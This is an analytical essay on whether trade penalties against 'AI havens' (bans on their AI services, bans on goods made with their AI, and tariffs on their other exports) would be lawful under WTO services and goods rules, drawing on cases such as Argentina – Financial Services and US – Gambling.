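# Trade penalties on AI havens: WTO limits and the national security exception

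## What penalties on AI havens have been proposed, and which trade rules do they meet?

An AI haven is a state whose laws or lax enforcement let AI developers escape the limits of an international AI agreement. It may have stayed out of the agreement, or joined and then failed to police its own companies. Under a trade penalty, the agreement's members would refuse a haven's AI services, turn back goods made with its AI, or raise tariffs on its other exports. Researchers have worked out some of these penalties in detail, but no government has imposed one because no such agreement is in force yet.

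Most states also have obligations under the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limit how far one member may shut out another's products. It is unclear whether the penalties would survive a WTO challenge. No WTO tribunal is known to have ruled on an AI restriction of this kind, so any answer must rely on the treaty texts and on cases about other subjects, such as beef and online gambling.

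### Why a coalition would reach for market access

Limits on AI are easy to undercut from abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than creating it, and that customers can reach many models online from any country. A developer who moves to a haven can therefore keep selling to the same customers. If one state wins business by relaxing its rules, others have a reason to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft under which a coalition would restrict frontier AI research, lists countries outside the agreement among the threats that could make it fail, along with secret state-backed projects inside it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for international coordination that leaves "no safe havens"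 for misaligned AI agents, those whose aims differ from what their makers intended.

The states that join such an agreement and penalize havens (the Coalition) cannot license, inspect or fine a company whose own government will not cooperate, but they can decide who sells in their own markets. They could instead refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safeguards, but Trager and colleagues think that route is too slow and too politicized for AI. Restricting market access needs no Security Council vote, because each state acts through its own law. The force of the restrictions depends on the size of the markets involved, since losing a few small ones might cost a haven less than it earns from the developers it attracts.

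### The certification proposal

The fullest design for such a sanction comes from the same 2023 report. Under this design, a group of states first sets up an International AI Organization (IAIO). Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a short summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could begin. The scheme does not strictly need a treaty, which Harack (2024) counts among its advantages in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

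The IAIO would then write minimum standards together with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of licences that every certified state would have to require at home. Developers would need a licence to build and deploy any model trained with more than a set amount of computation (their example is 10^24 floating point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training). The firms training such models would need another licence, and data centres above a certain size, such as those with more than 1,000 specialized chips, would also need one. Regulators would adjust the computation threshold as algorithms improved.

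The IAIO would certify jurisdictions rather than firms, which gives the proposal its name. Its auditors would check whether a state had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The nearest model is the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, which assesses whole countries on both their laws and their results and places the weak ones on a "black" or "grey" list. Under jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would not have to inspect every laboratory, and laboratories' secrets would stay in their own countries. But careful firms in uncertified states would be shut out along with reckless ones. This creates a problem because rules based on a product's origin draw close scrutiny under trade law.

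Participating states would enforce the certificates by banning imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but does not ground airlines itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Participating states could also refuse to export AI inputs such as advanced chips to uncertified states.

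The last element is optional. States could make the import and export bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from havens would lose its own certificate. Harack calls this "strong" enforcement. In the "basic" version, each state chooses whether to restrict trade. Strong enforcement is meant to prevent free riding. Punishing a violator normally harms the punisher too, so every state would prefer that another did it, and often nobody does. Under the strong version, punishment is the default, and states would have to organize to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks: the stronger agreement is harder to launch, and the departure of one key market could set off a cascade that weakens it or brings it down. The strong version may also be harder to defend legally. A state that must ban everything from uncertified jurisdictions has little room to exempt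 harmless products, and such flexibility tends to help a government defend a trade restriction.

### How far governments have come

Nothing like the IAIO exists. The AI principles of the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 are non-binding, and Tech Policy Press' *Why free trade agreements are the best bet* notes that no global body enforces them or settles disputes about them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are legally binding, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. If an IAIO were set up now and applied the 2023 sketch, most of these jurisdictions would probably fail, even though they had not set out to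 be havens. A Coalition would have to distinguish states that try to attract developers from states that have not yet legislated, or penalize both.

The most prominent official plan is British. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails:

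- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own AI legislation.

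Of the elements in the 2023 proposal, the Compact as announced would supply the standards and perhaps some checking of firms, but no certification of states and no trade penalty. Other groupings have a different purpose. The Pax Silica declaration brought 24 governments together to cooperate on secure AI supply chains, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, which does not describe it as certifying anyone's AI oversight.

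### A running example

There is no real case, so this section uses an invented one. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes a cap of this kind as its model, with the limit rising once an agreed condition is met. A Coalition state has joined the treaty and a haven has not, but both are WTO members. A firm in the haven trains a model well beyond the cap and sells access to it over the internet, including to customers in the Coalition state. Nobody has shown that the model has harmed anyone, but the Coalition objects that nobody in the haven was required to check for harm.

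Three penalties are open to the Coalition state:

- **Penalty A** is a ban on AI services from uncertified states. The haven firm can no longer sell access to its model to customers in the Coalition state.
- **Penalty B** is a ban on goods made with the AI of uncertified states. If a factory in the haven uses the model to design water pumps, the Coalition state turns the pumps away at the border.
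- **Penalty C** is a higher tariff on the haven's unrelated exports, say garments and cut flowers, which have no connection with AI at all.

The penalties are listed from most to least closely linked to the danger. Penalty A keeps out the thing that the Coalition fears. Under penalty B, the Coalition objects to how a pump was designed, even though the pump may be identical to one designed by a human engineer. This penalty is also hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell from a pump how much computation went into training the model that designed it. A garment poses no danger, so penalty C serves only to put pressure on the haven's government.

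The 2023 proposal includes penalty B, and its restriction on the "import or sale" of AI products would cover much of penalty A. Its enforcement chapter covers only AI products and their inputs. The closest language to penalty C is in Trager and colleagues' summary, where uncertified jurisdictions lose valuable trade relationships or "otherwise suffer negative consequences". A Coalition might still want penalty C because a haven may sell little AI to it directly, in which case a tariff on the haven's largest export industry would hurt the haven more than a ban on its AI products.

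### The WTO in brief

The WTO has 166 members (US Congressional Research Service, 2025). Together they account for over 98 percent of world trade, so most plausible havens are already members. Members don't have to be sovereign states. Hong Kong, for example, belongs as a separate customs territory.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and an agreement known as TRIPS covers intellectual property. Each WTO member also has its own schedules of promises, which list the highest tariff it may charge on each kind of good and the service sectors it has agreed to open. A subscription to the haven firm's model looks like a service and the pumps are goods, so penalty A mainly falls under GATS, while penalties B and C mainly fall under GATT.

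These agreements impose two duties of equal treatment. Most-favoured-nation treatment obliges a member to treat another member's products no worse than those of any other country; the WTO (1996) describes it as putting all members on an equal footing. National treatment obliges a member to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones. Both duties apply to all goods, but for services a member owes national treatment only in sectors where it has committed to it in its schedule. Both duties compare "like" products, roughly those that compete closely enough to be owed the same treatment, and much WTO litigation is about which products count as like. Banning a haven's pumps while admitting those from certified states raises the question of most-favoured-nation treatment.

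A WTO member that breaches an obligation may still have a defence under the general exceptions or the security exceptions. The general exceptions (GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV) excuse measures that serve listed aims, such as protecting life and health or public morals. Their opening clause, the chapeau, excludes measures that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably and those that are disguised restrictions on trade. The security exceptions (GATT Article XXI, GATS Article XIV *bis* and TRIPS Article 73) let a member act to protect its essential security interests. States have long disagreed about whether these clauses are self-judging, meaning left to the judgment of the government that invokes them. The leading ruling on this question is *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019).

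Only governments can bring WTO disputes. The International Trade Administration, a US agency that helps exporters, tells companies that they must work through their own governments. A firm in a haven would have to do the same, and should have little trouble persuading its government to bring a case. A WTO brochure on dispute settlement adds that a member need not show any specific legal or economic interest in the matter, so a third country that disliked the Coalition's policy might sue even if the haven chose not to. A panel set up for the case hears it first. Appeals go to a standing Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear any since December 2019.

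According to the brochure, WTO members' complaints from 1995 to 2014 invoked GATT 387 times and GATS 23 times. Predictions about penalty A, the ban on AI services, are therefore based on far fewer precedents than predictions about penalties on goods.

A haven outside the WTO has none of these protections. Most-favoured-nation treatment is owed to members, and a non-member cannot start a dispute. WTO law would therefore not stop the Coalition from imposing all three penalties on it, though another treaty between the two states might. Few states are outside the WTO, but not all of them are small. Ethiopia, with more than 130 million people, was still negotiating its entry in November 2026; the WTO (2026) reports that it had signed 11 of 17 bilateral market access agreements. Uzbekistan's talks were entering what the WTO (2026) called a critical phase. Neither is an AI haven, but a haven in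 their position would have no WTO right to most-favoured-nation tariff terms, which still apply to about 74 percent of world goods trade, according to the WTO's annual report for 2025. The Coalition would also have leverage if such a haven applied to join, since existing members can press an applicant for specific reforms, which could include AI oversight, before they admit it.

### The claim that the penalties are lawful

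In an appendix, Trager and colleagues write that import and export controls on AI products and their inputs are "prima facie" compatible with trade law, meaning lawful at first sight. They rely on both families of exceptions. They add that the restrictions would count as legitimate under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, another WTO agreement, which covers product rules and standards and relies heavily on international standards of the kind an IAIO could write.

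They expect a tribunal to apply a necessity test to the controls, weighing how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think the aim's importance can safely be assumed. The measure's contribution and the alternatives would depend on how states designed the controls. On balance, they think the controls would probably pass, provided they effectively reduced the risks.

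This is a reasonable opening position, but it takes up only two pages at the end of a paper about institutions, and much of it is conditional. The paper turns to the defences almost immediately, without first working out which duties the bans would breach. Penalty B deals entirely with goods that differ only in how they were made, and for these the paper says only that the exceptions can "arguably" apply. It also cites as support that the controls would follow internationally agreed standards, although in the most important case the haven never agreed to them. The claim does not cover penalty C, because garments and flowers are not AI products.

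Aaronson is less confident about trade restrictions on AI. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, she warns that governments could violate the norm of non-discrimination when they limit other countries' access to the building blocks of AI. Her examples are industrial policies and chip export controls rather than safety bans, so she disagrees with Trager and colleagues partly because they are discussing different policies. But a haven's lawyers would make the same argument against the Coalition's penalties.

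Trager and colleagues note in a footnote that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all, since WTO members have made no specific commitments about it. They assume that it does, in line with Appellate Body rulings on other emerging technologies. The assumption matters most for penalty A, because a Coalition state that never promised to open its market to AI services may have much less to justify under trade law.

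## Would blocking AI services from a haven breach WTO services rules?

A haven would challenge penalty A, the ban on its AI services, mainly under GATS. The GATS most-favoured-nation rule applies to almost every service, whatever the Coalition state has promised. The rules on market access and national treatment, and much of the law on domestic regulation, bind the state only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. A state that made no promises about AI services could therefore still face a most-favoured-nation claim.

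### Does GATS cover paid access to a remote model?

Trager and colleagues assumed that trade law covers AI, but called the point debatable. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, sees little doubt that it does. GATS applies to any measure "affecting trade in services", whatever the technology, and the Appellate Body has already applied an old promise to a newer way of delivering a service. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the United States complained about China's limits on foreign firms distributing music online. China had promised to open the distribution of sound recordings when it joined the WTO, but argued that this meant physical recordings. The Appellate Body held that the words were generic enough for their coverage to change over time, and that it did not matter whether electronic distribution had been feasible when China made the promise. Chander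 concludes that a promise about insurance decisions also covers decisions made by an AI, an inference that goes only slightly beyond the ruling.

The haven might prefer to call its model a good, since national treatment applies to all goods but only to some services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the classification as unresolved but rejects a general "goods" label. Paid remote access fits the "service" label well, because the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) stay on the firm's servers and the customer receives only answers. A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify.

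GATS divides trade in services into four modes of supply, and governments make separate promises for each:

- **Mode 1, cross-border supply:** the firm stays in the haven and serves customers in the Coalition state over the internet, as in the running example.
- **Mode 2, consumption abroad:** a customer from the Coalition state uses the model while visiting the haven.
- **Mode 3, commercial presence:** the firm opens a subsidiary or a data centre in the Coalition state.
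- **Mode 4, presence of natural persons:** the firm sends engineers to adapt the model at a customer's offices.

Whether a block breaches WTO services rules can depend on the mode of supply. Chander notes that governments are often reluctant to let foreign financial firms sell from abroad, and limit their promises to firms that set up locally, where regulators can supervise them. A Coalition state whose schedule is limited in this way could block the haven firm's website without breaking a market access promise, but it could not shut out the firm's local subsidiary so easily.

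### Which heading, and whose schedule?

Many schedules follow a 1991 United Nations product list, the provisional Central Product Classification (CPC), and each service is supposed to fall under only one heading. AI doesn't fit neatly under one, because it could count as data processing (CPC 843), a database service (CPC 844) or whatever service the customer ends up receiving.

Chander considers a phone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The app processes data, but under the CPC's rules the more specific heading applies, so it probably counts as a health service (CPC 931). The panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012) doubted that anyone can reliably say which heading is more specific. It asked whether several component services add up to one integrated service, as they do when a card network handles a payment, and then used the heading that describes the whole.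 Both methods put the app under health. A government that had opened data processing but not medicine could probably ban the app without breaking a market access commitment.

Neither method gives as clear an answer for the haven firm's general-purpose model. If a law firm, a hospital and a software company all buy the same subscription, they are all buying computation on data they send in, so data processing looks like the best heading. CPC 843 has a subclass for time-sharing, the renting of time on someone else's computer. The Coalition state could reply that the firm is selling legal work and medical diagnosis in one package, and that it never agreed to admit either. That argument would be stronger against a product built for lawyers or doctors than against plain access to a model. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, lists classification, the modes of supply and the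 concept of likeness among the factors that make the reach of GATS over AI policy uncertain.

How much the heading matters depends on the schedule. An entry of "none" means that the government keeps no limits on foreign suppliers, and "unbound" means that it has promised nothing. Three schedules give different results:

| Schedule | Relevant promises | Effect on penalty A |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "None" for cross-border data processing; in health, hospitals but not doctors' services | A ban on the general model meets a market access promise; a ban on AI diagnosis alone probably does not |
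| European Union | "None" for cross-border data processing | A ban on the general model meets a market access promise |
| Bangladesh | Little beyond telecommunications and five-star hotels | Probably no market access or national treatment promise to break |

Chander counts at least 77 countries with some commitment on data processing, though some of these commitments may be narrower than the full heading. The two largest Western markets made the broadest commitments, which is inconvenient for a Coalition because it most needs large, rich markets to take part.

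### Most-favoured-nation treatment and the tax haven case

Article II of GATS protects the haven even against a Coalition state with a schedule like Bangladesh's. It requires each member to treat other members' services and suppliers, "immediately and unconditionally", no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. Penalty A admits AI services from certified states and excludes the haven's. Governments could list exemptions from Article II when they joined, but a member that wants a new one now needs a waiver from the other members. The dispute would therefore depend on whether the haven's AI services are "like" those from certified states.

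The closest precedent is a tax haven case, *Argentina – Financial Services*, in which Panama challenged penalties that Argentina had placed on dealings with countries it considered uncooperative on tax. Miles (2016), in *Argentina wins WTO appeal in case targeting Panama tax practices*, reported that it was the first WTO dispute over steps against "harmful tax practices". It was also the first financial services dispute to reach the Appellate Body, according to Delimatsis and Hoekman, in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*. Argentina's approach closely resembled jurisdictional certification because it sorted whole countries by how their governments behaved, then penalized dealings with firms from the uncooperative ones, whatever the firms themselves had done.

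The WTO Appellate Body's *Argentina* (2016) sets out the scheme. Under a 2013 decree, a country counted as cooperative if it exchanged tax information with Argentina under an agreement, or had begun negotiating one. Eight measures applied to the rest:

| Subject | What Argentina did when an uncooperative country was involved |
|---|---|
| 1. Interest payments | Presumed that the lender's whole receipt was profit, against 43 percent for lenders in cooperative countries, which raised the tax from 15.05 to 35 percent |
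| 2. Incoming funds | Presumed that the money was an unjustified gain unless the Argentine taxpayer proved otherwise |
| 3. Pricing | Made taxpayers value transactions under the stricter rules meant for related companies |
| 4. Expenses | Let taxpayers deduct a cost only when they paid it, not when they incurred it |
| 5. Reinsurance | Required foreign reinsurers to meet extra conditions on supervision and money laundering |
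| 6. Capital market | Let brokers take orders only from intermediaries whose regulator had a cooperation agreement with Argentina's |
| 7. Branches | Made companies prove real business activity before registering a branch in Buenos Aires |
| 8. Foreign exchange | Required central bank permission to buy foreign currency for taking an investment home |

Argentina argued that the measures followed recommendations of the Global Forum, an OECD-linked body on tax transparency, and of the Financial Action Task Force. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification scheme on the Task Force.

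#### What the panel decided

In September 2015 the panel found that all eight measures breached Article II. When a measure separates suppliers by origin alone, panels may presume that the suppliers are like, because some will differ only in origin. The panel held that Argentina's distinction was "due to origin", but added that a country's place on the list depended on its regulatory framework rather than on origin as such. It then tried to determine whether Argentina's access to tax information affected competition between the two groups of suppliers. It gave up because the cooperative list included countries that shared no tax information with Argentina, and found that the services were like "by reason of origin".

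Panama was an example of the problem. Argentina had classed it as uncooperative for years, then moved it to the cooperative list after the WTO set up the panel, even though Panama had no agreement to exchange information with Argentina and was not negotiating one.

Argentina defended six of the measures under Article XIV(c), the general exception for measures necessary to secure compliance with a member's own WTO-consistent laws. The panel accepted most of this defence. It considered protection of the tax system vitally important and found that each measure contributed to it. None of the measures was a ban, their effect on trade was limited, and Panama had named no specific alternative that would work as well and restrict trade less. But Argentina lost under the chapeau, the article's opening clause, because the panel found its application of the measures arbitrary and unjustifiable. The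 two remaining measures failed under a separate exception for prudential financial regulation because the panel saw no rational link between them and the reasons Argentina gave.

*WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015), a post on the IELP Blog, which covers international economic law, traced the only violation to Argentina's irrational listing and concluded that the panel had otherwise accepted some sanctions against tax havens. Another post on the blog, *Panama Appeals the Argentina* (2015), inferred that, oddly, Argentina might have complied by making its measures more restrictive. A Coalition would risk the same violation if it certified an ally with poor oversight or gave states credit for promising to legislate. Stricter and more consistent certification would be easier to defend.

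#### What the Appellate Body reversed

In April 2016 the Appellate Body reversed the finding of likeness, which defeated the rest of the case against Argentina. Likeness can be presumed only where origin is the exclusive basis for the distinction, and the panel had never found that it was. The panel should therefore have compared the services and suppliers themselves. Without likeness, there was no breach of Article II and so no need for an exception. *How to Disappear a Panel Report* (Tucker, 2016) describes how the Appellate Body used this single point to undo all the panel's major findings.

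Panama's defeat supports penalty A less than it appears to. The Appellate Body said it took no view on whether the services were like. It still interpreted "treatment no less favourable", because Panama's appeal raised points about the meaning of GATS, and it agreed with Panama's reading. The panel had cleared three of the measures under national treatment on the ground that they offset an "unintended competitive advantage" that tax secrecy gave to foreign firms. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning and held that a measure is less favourable treatment if it worsens the conditions of competition for like foreign services. A government must then justify its reasons for the measure under an exception.

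Under the 2016 ruling, a government may not discriminate against like foreign services to cancel an advantage they owe to lax regulation in their home country. A Coalition therefore could not use the natural argument that penalty A merely offsets the cost of safety tests and licences, which a firm in a haven avoids.

The WTO Appellate Body also held that Panama had failed to show that the panel erred in accepting the Article XIV(c) defence before it turned to the chapeau. That only partly helps a Coalition, because Argentina had imposed taxes, paperwork and conditions, and the panel gave weight to the absence of a ban. The Appellate Body recalled that an import ban is the most trade-restrictive type of measure. Penalty A is a ban, so it would need a stronger justification than Argentina's measures did.

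### Could AI oversight make two services unlike?

A haven would probably begin with the presumption, arguing that a ban on AI from listed states distinguishes suppliers only by origin. The Coalition would answer that it lists states according to their oversight. Panama responded to a similar argument by pointing out that governments always have some reason for treating countries differently, and that a reason does not change what a measure does on its face. The Appellate Body did not settle this point, but it said that the presumption has a narrower scope for services than for goods, partly because the supplier matters as well as the service, and domestic regulation can shape both. A respondent can defeat the presumption by showing that the distinction is not based only on origin, or by providing evidence that some other factor affects competition. A panel must then make the full comparison.

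Services and their suppliers are compared by how they compete in the market. The Appellate Body adapted the tests used for goods, so a panel may look at the characteristics of the services and their suppliers, what customers use them for, what customers prefer and how the services are classified. A model from a certified state, trained below the computing cap and properly inspected, may answer the same questions for the same customers under the same CPC heading as a haven firm's model trained well above the cap. Oversight makes the two unlike only if it changes how they compete. As evidence of that, the Coalition could look for hospitals or banks that refuse to buy models without government-supervised testing, or for insurers that will not cover the use of such models. An opinion poll in favour of AI safety would be weaker evidence, since people can support safety and still buy the cheaper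 model.

The Coalition's own case for penalties makes this harder. It fears havens because developers there can keep selling to the same customers. By arguing this, it accepts that the two groups of services compete, which is most of what the haven has to prove. A ban would be less necessary if customers already avoided unsupervised models.

A better argument draws on how governments regulate services generally. Customers often cannot judge the quality of a service from the result, so governments look at how the supplier works. They license accountants and engineers, and Chander sees no reason to treat AI differently. Chander also adapts Steve Charnovitz's distinction, drawn for goods, among rules on how a supplier produces something, rules on the supplier's own characteristics, and rules that depend on the exporting country's law. An accountant's license depends on what the accountant has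 done, whereas Penalty A depends on the exporting country's law, so it would exclude even a haven firm that voluntarily stayed below the cap and hired outside auditors. The haven would be wise to build its complaint around such a firm, because its service might be identical to a certified one in every respect a customer could care about.

General-purpose models therefore seem more likely than not to count as "like" services. If a panel agreed, a breach of Article II would follow almost automatically, because an outright ban plainly worsens the conditions of competition for the haven's services. No tribunal has compared two AI services in this way, and good evidence about buyers could change the result.

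### Market access and the zero quota

Article XVI prohibits six kinds of limit, including quotas on the number of suppliers and on the quantity of a service, in any sector that a member has opened without reservation. *US – Gambling* (2005) decided whether a ban, which contains no number, counts as one of these limits.

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained that American law kept its operators out of the United States. Three federal statutes (the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act) and some state laws prohibited remote gambling. The United States had entered "none" in its schedule for the cross-border supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)". It argued that it had never intended to open its gambling market, and that the exclusion of "sporting" services covered gambling. The panel and the Appellate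 Body found that the entry included gambling. The Appellate Body relied on the classification list and guidelines that governments had used to draw up their schedules.

The Appellate Body then upheld the finding that a complete prohibition amounts to a quota of zero and so breaches Article XVI. It limited this finding to the three federal statutes, because Antigua had not properly made its case against the state laws. The United States also raised a public morals defense, which falls under the general exceptions.

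Chander applies the zero-quota reasoning to an imagined ban on automated insurance decisions. The reasoning fits penalty A at least as well, since the haven firm also sells from abroad over the internet, and the United States and the European Union entered "none" (no limitations) for data processing. A government that had only payroll calculations in mind when it made that commitment would be in much the same position as the United States was with gambling. The American statutes covered remote gambling from everywhere, whereas penalty A would exclude only some countries. Penalty A should still breach Article XVI, because the article protects the suppliers of "any other Member", and the haven's suppliers would face a quota of zero.

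A measure that set conditions on haven firms instead of blocking them might not breach Article XVI. Panama also brought an Article XVI claim against Argentina's reinsurance rules, which the panel dismissed, according to its conclusions published by the WTO. Argentina had earlier banned reinsurance from uncooperative countries, but by March 2014 it had replaced the ban with conditions that a foreign reinsurer could meet. A reinsurer from an uncooperative country could, for example, show that its supervisor had signed a cooperation agreement with Argentina's. A Coalition state could likewise let a haven firm qualify on its own by accepting outside inspection and proving that it had stayed below the cap. The state could then argue that it was setting conditions, not a quota. That argument would fail, or should fail, if no haven firm could meet the conditions in practice.

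### National treatment and domestic regulation

Where a Coalition state has promised national treatment for a sector and mode, Article XVII requires it to treat the haven's services no less favorably than its own like services. If local developers may sell general-purpose models and the haven's developers may not, whether the state has breached this rule again depends on whether the services are "like".

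Many Coalition states have no frontier developer, so it is less clear which domestic services a haven's AI services would be compared with. A haven might point to local firms that use human workers for translation or diagnosis. Chander asks whether medical diagnosis by AI is "like" diagnosis by a person, and finds that existing rules give no clear answer. The United States made a related argument in *US – Gambling*, that an online casino differs from a real one because software produces the results. The panel never ruled on national treatment, so the argument remains untested, but it could matter a good deal for states that use AI services without developing the underlying models.

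A government can avoid most of these difficulties by applying one rule to every model. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should handle the risks of Chinese models as it would those of any other model, through mandatory safety testing. Whether a firm passed would not depend on where it was based. Chander accepts that governments can have good reasons to look closely at foreign AI, because it may fail in places unlike those it was trained for. Volvo's animal detection system, for example, at first had trouble with kangaroos because of the way they jump. But Chander warns that stricter requirements for foreign firms invite a discrimination claim and need proper justification. Uniform testing keeps unsafe models off the Coalition's market, but it does not stop a haven developer from training a dangerous model that it never offers there.

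Article VI, on domestic regulation, covers testing and licensing rules. In sectors where a member has made commitments, it must administer its general rules in a reasonable, objective and impartial way. It also may not undermine those commitments with licensing requirements or technical standards that are opaque, or more burdensome than the quality of the service requires, if nobody could reasonably have expected them when it made the commitments. A licensing rule can work as a ban, as in Chander's example of a country that allows only licensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI.

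Article VI also gives some weight to international standards, but only if they come from bodies open to all WTO members. Standards written by the International AI Organization described in the 2023 proposal could therefore help a Coalition state if any WTO member could join the organization.

Article VII offers another possible model for certification because it allows a member to recognize licences and certificates issued in particular countries, either by agreement or on its own initiative. A Coalition state could present certification as recognition of the licences that other certified states give their developers. But Article VII also requires the Coalition state to give states outside the scheme an adequate opportunity to show that their own licences or standards deserve recognition, and it forbids recognition that works as a means of discrimination. It therefore provides stronger support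 for faster market access for developers from certified states than for excluding all other developers.

### Where does an AI service come from?

A firm incorporated in a haven might train its model in one country, run it on rented servers in another and sell access from a third. The GATS rules of origin are in Article XXVIII, which was written in 1994. In the Argentine case, the Appellate Body cited them as one reason why origin is more complicated for services than for goods.

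For cross-border trade, a service belongs to the member from whose territory the supplier provides it. The definition leaves open whether, for a remote model, that means the location of the servers or of the business that runs them. A company belongs to the member under whose law it was set up, as long as it does substantive business there or in another WTO member. If it supplies the service through a local subsidiary, the subsidiary's nationality depends on who owns more than half its equity or can appoint most of its directors. None of these rules depends on where a developer trained the model, which is the fact the Coalition cares about most.

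If the haven firm moves its model to servers in a certified state, the service may then originate there. But the firm is still a haven supplier, and Article II protects suppliers as well as services, so the haven would keep at least part of its claim.

Suppose an independent cloud company in the certified state licenses the model and sells access under its own name. Both the service and the supplier then appear to belong to the certified state. If another Coalition state blocks the sale because of where the model was trained, its partner, the certified state, has the clearest complaint. If it allows the sale, the haven's developer still earns money from the Coalition's customers. The members would do well to settle this in their agreement, for example by promising not to challenge one another's restrictions on such resale.

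Article XXVII of GATS lets a member deny the agreement's benefits if it establishes that the service comes from a non-member's territory, or that the company is not really a supplier of another WTO member. A state could use this against a developer in a non-member state that opened an empty office in a WTO member to gain protection, but not against a genuine firm from a haven that is itself a WTO member, because poor AI oversight is not a ground for denial.

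### Government purchasing

A Coalition government has much more freedom over what it buys for itself. Under Article XIII, the duties of most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment do not apply to rules on services that government agencies buy for governmental purposes. The exemption does not cover services bought for commercial resale or for use in supplying services for commercial sale. So a ministry could refuse to buy a haven's AI for its own staff without needing an exception.

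To see where the exemption ends, suppose the United States barred federal contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for government work. Suppose it also barred operators of sensitive infrastructure, such as power grids, from using them at all.

The GATS exemption for government procurement would apply differently to the two bars. A rule about which AI services federal agencies buy for their own use fits the exemption well. A rule that reached a contractor's other business would fit less well, because it would govern more than the government's purchases. A bar on infrastructure would fall outside the exemption if the operators were private, because a private electricity company that chooses a model for its own control room is not a government agency buying for governmental purposes.

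China might still struggle to bring a services claim in either case. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on American servers, the service supplier is American, and it is not obvious which Chinese service the rule restricts.

Some governments have further duties under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the members that have joined it and covers only the agencies and purchases each has listed. A haven that has joined could challenge a ban on government purchases of its AI services where those lists cover them. A government that bans purchases from other havens runs little legal risk under WTO rules, and if it is a large buyer of AI, the ban could cost those havens' developers substantial revenue.

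## Would blocking goods made with a haven's AI, or taxing its other exports, breach WTO goods rules?

A Coalition state has less freedom on goods than on services, because GATT's rules on import bans, most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment cover every product. Only the limits on tariffs depend on a member's schedule. Penalty C, the higher tariff on a haven's unrelated exports, is easier to judge than penalty B, the ban on goods made with its AI.

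### A tariff on garments and cut flowers

Article I of GATT, the most-favoured-nation rule for goods, covers advantages such as lower tariffs. Suppose the Coalition state charges 12 percent on cotton shirts from certified states and raises the rate to 30 percent for the haven's. The shirts have nothing to do with AI, and the state distinguishes them only by origin, so the haven could easily show that they are alike. The higher tariff would breach Article I as soon as it took effect.

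In most cases the state would also breach Article II, which makes the tariff ceilings in its schedule binding. If the ceiling for shirts is 12 percent, a 30 percent tariff exceeds it. Some members, many of them developing countries, have ceilings far above the tariffs they charge. A member with a 40 percent ceiling could charge the haven 30 percent without breaching Article II, but it would still breach Article I if certified states paid only 12 percent. To avoid both breaches, it would have to charge everyone 30 percent, which would punish its partners along with the haven.

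The Coalition might reply that the haven can escape the tariff at any time by tightening its laws. In *Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), a case from before the WTO existed, Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies but exempted goods from countries whose family allowance systems resembled its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and the panel found that Belgium could not limit the exemption to those countries. An AI certificate likewise makes an exemption depend on the exporting country's laws.

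Withdrawing a tariff preference is safer than adding a penalty. Many rich countries charge developing countries less than their ordinary tariff, which the WTO permits under the Enabling Clause. If the haven receives this lower rate, a Coalition state could return it to the ordinary rate without exceeding any tariff ceiling. This could still breach Article I. In *EC – Tariff Preferences* (2004), the European Union lost a case over extra preferences for a closed list of countries fighting drug trafficking, because it had set no criteria by which other countries with the same problem could qualify. The Coalition would need open criteria and would have to explain how AI oversight answers a development need, which looks like a strained argument. The pressure on the haven would also be limited, because the tariff on its goods would rise only to the ordinary rate.

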